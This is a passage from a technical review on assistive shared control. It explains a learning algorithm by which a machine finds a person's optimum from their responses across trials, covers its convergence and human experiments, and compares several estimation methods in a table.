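A machine may not need to know the cost function. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, consider a person who controls *h* and a machine that controls *m*. They share the cost ½h² + ½m², which only the person can see. Both *h* and *m* are measured from an optimum that the machine has to find.

The machine starts with a guess, ĥ and m̂, and improves it in rounds. The simplest version has two ten-second trials in each round:

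- The machine holds *m* at m̂. The position where the person settles becomes the new ĥ.
- The machine follows the person, using the guess from the start of the round, so that m = m̂ + (h − ĥ). The value where *m* settles becomes the new m̂.

Suppose ĥ is already right but m̂ is 0.65 too high. In the first trial, the person stays at zero. In the second, moving *h* moves *m* equally far, so the person does best by going to −0.325, which brings *m* down to 0.325. The machine adopts that value, and its error halves again in every later round.

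The guess stops changing only when the person has no reason to move in either trial. The cost is then flat in two different directions, which for a bowl-shaped cost happens only at the minimum. The argument requires people to find their best response and have the same objective in both trials. If being followed by the machine changes what they want, the guess may settle at a point that is best under neither objective.

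Isa and colleagues leave the general conditions for convergence to future work, and how fast the algorithm converges can vary a lot. In the earlier steering example, one person's weight of 0.8 on the machine's torque makes them want the machine to do half the correction. For that person, with the settings above, the algorithm would eventually remove only about 6% of the remaining error per round. If the machine moved against the person in the second trial instead of with them, the algorithm would remove about a third.

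As in the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, people saw the cost on a screen and had to keep it as small as possible. Here, the size of a circle showed the cost. Eighty people played the simplest version, with the machine starting from eight different guesses. The machine's guess approached the optimum within ten rounds, much as the theory predicted. The same happened with 60 other people in versions where the person, the machine or both controlled two quantities. When both did, each round took five trials of 25 seconds, so ten rounds lasted about 21 minutes.

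In everyday use, where no cost is displayed, the algorithm would optimise for whatever objective people's behaviour reflects while they are being helped. If a patient dislikes effort but doesn't mind the robot's force, it is optimal for the robot to do everything, even if recovery depends on the patient's effort. If help has made someone less demanding, the algorithm will follow their less demanding preferences, whether or not those are the ones that should count. It also produces no weights, so engineers can't use it to detect such a change or to design a different machine.

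### What each method costs

| Method | What it holds constant | Unassisted trials | Disturbance to the user | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the help | The weight and the expected fraction of help | Optional, but useful as a check | At least three levels of help, each held until behaviour settles | Very little |
| Varga | The form of the cost function and Nash play | None | Help can change every second | Repeated optimisation during use |
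| Bianchin and colleagues | The weights within an episode and Nash play | None, but needs a reasonable first guess | None from the estimation itself | Small updates, with thousands of simulations for the forecasts |
| Ascencio Trejo and colleagues | The objective | None, if the objective is already known | None from the estimation itself | Ten training stages beforehand, then small updates |
| Kille and colleagues | The person's costs and noise | 75 movements in the trial of the procedure | Little once the controller is running | Fitting a model and controller for each person |
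| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | Preferences across contexts | None | About 50 questions per feature | Training small neural networks |
| Isa and colleagues | The cost across trials | None | The machine's behaviour changes in every trial | Almost none |

The methods that disturb people least make the strongest assumptions about what people expect from the machine. For a steering assistant used every day, checking those assumptions would probably justify a few planned changes in the level of help. The assistant could hold each of three levels for several drives, occasionally ask what the driver expects it to do, and tell the driver that the motor is off for a short stretch of safe road. Between these checks, a Bayesian estimator could track smaller changes, as long as its uncertainty increases whenever the level of help is new.
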